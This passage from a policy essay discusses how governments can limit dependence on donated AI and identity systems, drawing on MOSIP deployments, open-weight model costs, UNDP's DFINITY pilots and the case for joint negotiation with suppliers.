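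A government with little bargaining power could start by asking for export and publication clauses, which cost the supplier almost nothing. It should put them in a contract or grant agreement, not a memorandum of understanding. Even then, suing a foreign company over a broken promise is slow and expensive. It is safer for the ministry not to depend on the supplier's cooperation, for example by copying its prompts and conversation records to its own servers every month.

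### An open identity platform

A government that runs open software doesn't need a supplier's permission to keep using it. The most relevant example is MOSIP, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform. The International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore launched it in 2018 with money from the Gates Foundation and other donors. Many governments had bought identity systems that stored fingerprints in a format only one company's software could read. MOSIP's code is free to use and change, and it connects scanners, matching software and card printers through published standards, so a government can replace one part and keep the rest.

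Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026) reports that MOSIP had 29 partner countries and more than 161 million registered people by the end of 2025. A country can run a free pilot, usually with two or three thousand people over three to four months, and owes nothing if it stops there. Ethiopia's engineers downloaded the code and built a test version before there was an agreement, and the country has since registered more than 32 million people. Morocco uses MOSIP to check who is entitled to social benefits and has enrolled over 23 million people.

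Uganda's experience shows what it takes to move off an existing system. Rosemary Kisembo, who heads its identity authority, said the old proprietary system was very good, but that changing it became very difficult once the vendor's contract ran out. Staff then moved more than 28 million records to MOSIP. In the first three months they moved about 8,000 a day, a pace that would have taken more than nine years. With an election approaching, they aimed for over 300,000 a day, which would take about 93 days. They also found about 200,000 duplicate records. Kisembo said the authority had not yet solved citizens' main complaint, the long wait for a card.

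Progress elsewhere has been slower. Sierra Leone tried MOSIP because annual licence fees for its commercial system had become a burden. It finished a successful pilot in early 2024 and was still moving its records in 2026. Morocco wants to add facial recognition, but it first has to upgrade to a version of MOSIP that came out in 2022.

Biometric Update covers the identity industry, and most of these results come from the officials in charge, so the registration figures are better evidence than the judgements of success. There is also no independent comparison of what MOSIP and a commercial system cost over ten years.

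### What free software still costs

Yodahe Zemichael, who runs Ethiopia's programme, recommends MOSIP to other countries but warns that it is "free to license", not "free to run". A government needs its own team to install, secure and update it. Morocco had to recruit and train more than 5,000 people for its registration centres.

Operating costs make up more than a quarter of an identity system's total cost over ten years, according to Biometric Update's *Direction for open source DPI sustainability, local ownership established* (2026). Jaume Dubois, a consultant who led a conference session on the subject, said that identity projects last ten to fifteen years but a World Bank programme usually lasts five. Most governments therefore lose their funding before the system earns anything from fees, such as those banks pay to check customers' identities.

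Biometric Update's *Madagascar’s last-mile civil registration strategy closing digital ID inclusion gap* reported that the World Bank had supported the country's digital identity project with $143 million and that more than 3.25 million people had enrolled. Biometric Update's *Madagascar’s digital governance, ID project timeline extended to 2026* reported that the project's closing date had already moved to 30 June 2026. Dubois expected the money to run out before the system could pay for itself, and thought another year or two would have been enough. Free AI licences can leave the same gap, because the gift covers the initial costs but the ministry has to fund the running costs.

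Aid can be tied even when the software is open. India is helping Sri Lanka to build an identity system on MOSIP, on condition that an Indian firm installs it. A Sri Lankan company will take over after the launch. Sri Lanka gets a contractor from a country with long experience of such systems, but cannot look for a cheaper or better one elsewhere. If it later has a dispute with the company that runs the system, it can still hire another that knows MOSIP.

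### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model gives a ministry similar protection, but it needs more computing power than an identity database. Suppose a ministry rents two machines, each able to run a medium-sized model, at $2 an hour day and night. That comes to about $35,000 a year, and two engineers at $30,000 each bring the total to $95,000. A commercial licence at $15 a month costs $180 a year per user, so the ministry's own model becomes cheaper at about 530 users. With many more users the ministry would need more machines, and a medium-sized model would do some tasks worse than the commercial product. A smaller office would pay more to run its own model, in return for a service nobody else can withdraw.

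Rented machines are a weak point in that plan. Lelapa, an African company with its own language model, InkubaLM, rents chips overseas and works during Silicon Valley's night to get time on them, according to the blog ICTworks. A ministry that rents abroad can still lose access to the machines, but it can load its copy of the model onto another provider's. ICTworks suggests that African governments own the basic parts of a service, so that nobody can revoke them, and borrow the most advanced models on terms that let them leave. They might then miss an upgrade, but that is easier to plan for than losing a tool already in use.

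The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is trying another approach. In August it announced that it would test government applications on locally controlled infrastructure with DFINITY, a Swiss non-profit foundation that runs a decentralised computing network (UNDP, 2026). DFINITY's Caffeine platform lets people build software with AI, which could help a ministry with few programmers. The work follows a memorandum with Pakistan, signed in February and described in Axios' *Pakistan moves towards sovereign AI* (2026). The chair of Pakistan's digital authority says several of the country's applications already run on DFINITY's tools.

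UNDP planned to choose five countries within about a month, according to Axios' *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (2026), but doesn't appear to have named them publicly. One possible project would use AI to analyse medical scans from about 200,000 patients while the government keeps control of the data. UNDP will judge the pilots on criteria that include cost, ease of use and whether officials think the technology is worth expanding.

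Those criteria would not show whether a ministry had swapped dependence on an American cloud company for dependence on DFINITY. UNDP could find out by paying another contractor to move one finished application off the network and recording how long the move took. UNDP should also ask which company's language model writes the software. If that model became unavailable, the finished applications might keep running, but the ministry would need another way to change them.

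### Negotiating together

Governments have more bargaining power when they negotiate together, because a supplier would be more reluctant to lose ten ministries than one small one. Governments in the Americas have used this advantage since the late 1970s to buy vaccines through a joint fund at the Pan American Health Organization. AI is harder to buy jointly because countries need different languages and services. But the draft clauses on notice, export and audit would be much the same everywhere, so governments could agree on those and still choose their own products.

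Some of the political support needed for joint negotiation exists. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published draft AI policies since January 2025 that call dependence on US technology companies a threat to their security and sovereignty, according to the news site Rest of World. Sofi argues that the African Union could set common terms through its existing work on AI governance, without a new treaty.

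African governments have often signed similar agreements separately. George reports that 34 countries had signed health agreements with the United States by August 2026. Uganda's agreement lets American officials see live data in nine of its national health databases for seven years, although the shared data is supposed to leave out personal identifiers. US senators asked whether companies could use such data to train AI, and have had no public answer. A country still negotiating would gain a good deal from reading the agreements others have signed.

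The main objection to joint negotiation is that it takes too long. The African Union adopted its convention on cyber security and data protection in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, after fifteen states had ratified it. A free licence would have expired several times in that period. Governments also have different interests. Rwanda hopes to become the regional leader in AI, so it may not want to share the attention it gets from suppliers. A company that dislikes the common terms can also sign with any government willing to accept different ones.

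Smaller groups could move faster. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all use Swahili, so their health ministries could write one set of test questions and divide the marking between their doctors. They could also ask for a clause that gives each of them any better terms the supplier later offers another, so that signing early would not leave a country with worse terms. But the supplier would be less willing to improve terms for one country if it then had to improve them for all.

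A large funder could act faster still, because it could decide alone, without a vote among governments. The Gates Foundation, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could write the same exit terms into every grant that pays for AI in a public service. But the foundation would choose the terms, and it might give more weight to starting programmes quickly than to what a ministry will pay in year five.

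### Would conditions drive donors away?

Conditions could lead to deaths if they delay a useful service. Sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly six million health workers, George notes, and Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, wants the work on languages to go "full speed ahead". The Nairobi trial of an AI tool for clinicians allows a rough estimate of the effect of a delay. If 1,000 clinics each saw about 63 patients a day, as Penda's do, they would see some 5.7 million patients in three months. The trial's results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. If those results held across the 1,000 clinics, the effect of a three-month delay could range from causing about 74,000 additional failures to preventing about 5,700.

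Negotiating would delay clinics only if they were otherwise ready to start. Most would first need computers, electronic records and training, and Penda had prepared for years. A ministry can negotiate while that work goes on. It can also start immediately in a few clinics under a simple fixed-term agreement, and insist on the other terms before connecting the system to national records.

It is harder to say how many donors would withdraw. The OECD's donors worried about this when they untied their aid, and their recommendation asks them to ensure that aid to the poorest countries doesn't fall as a result. For AI, Zhou's comments suggest that a large donor and a supplier will adjust their plans when governments raise concerns. Suppliers also have reasons to accept modest terms, because these agreements bring them publicity and future customers. But there is no record of a small ministry demanding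 all six clauses and getting them.

A ministry with several offers of donated AI can ask each company for the same contract terms and see which agrees, as Rwanda's health ministry could with Anthropic and OpenAI. A ministry with only one offer, perhaps because few models handle its language well, risks more by insisting on terms. It could accept the gift, set its own date for a review, save its own copies of prompts and conversations, and keep the old way of working in at least one office.
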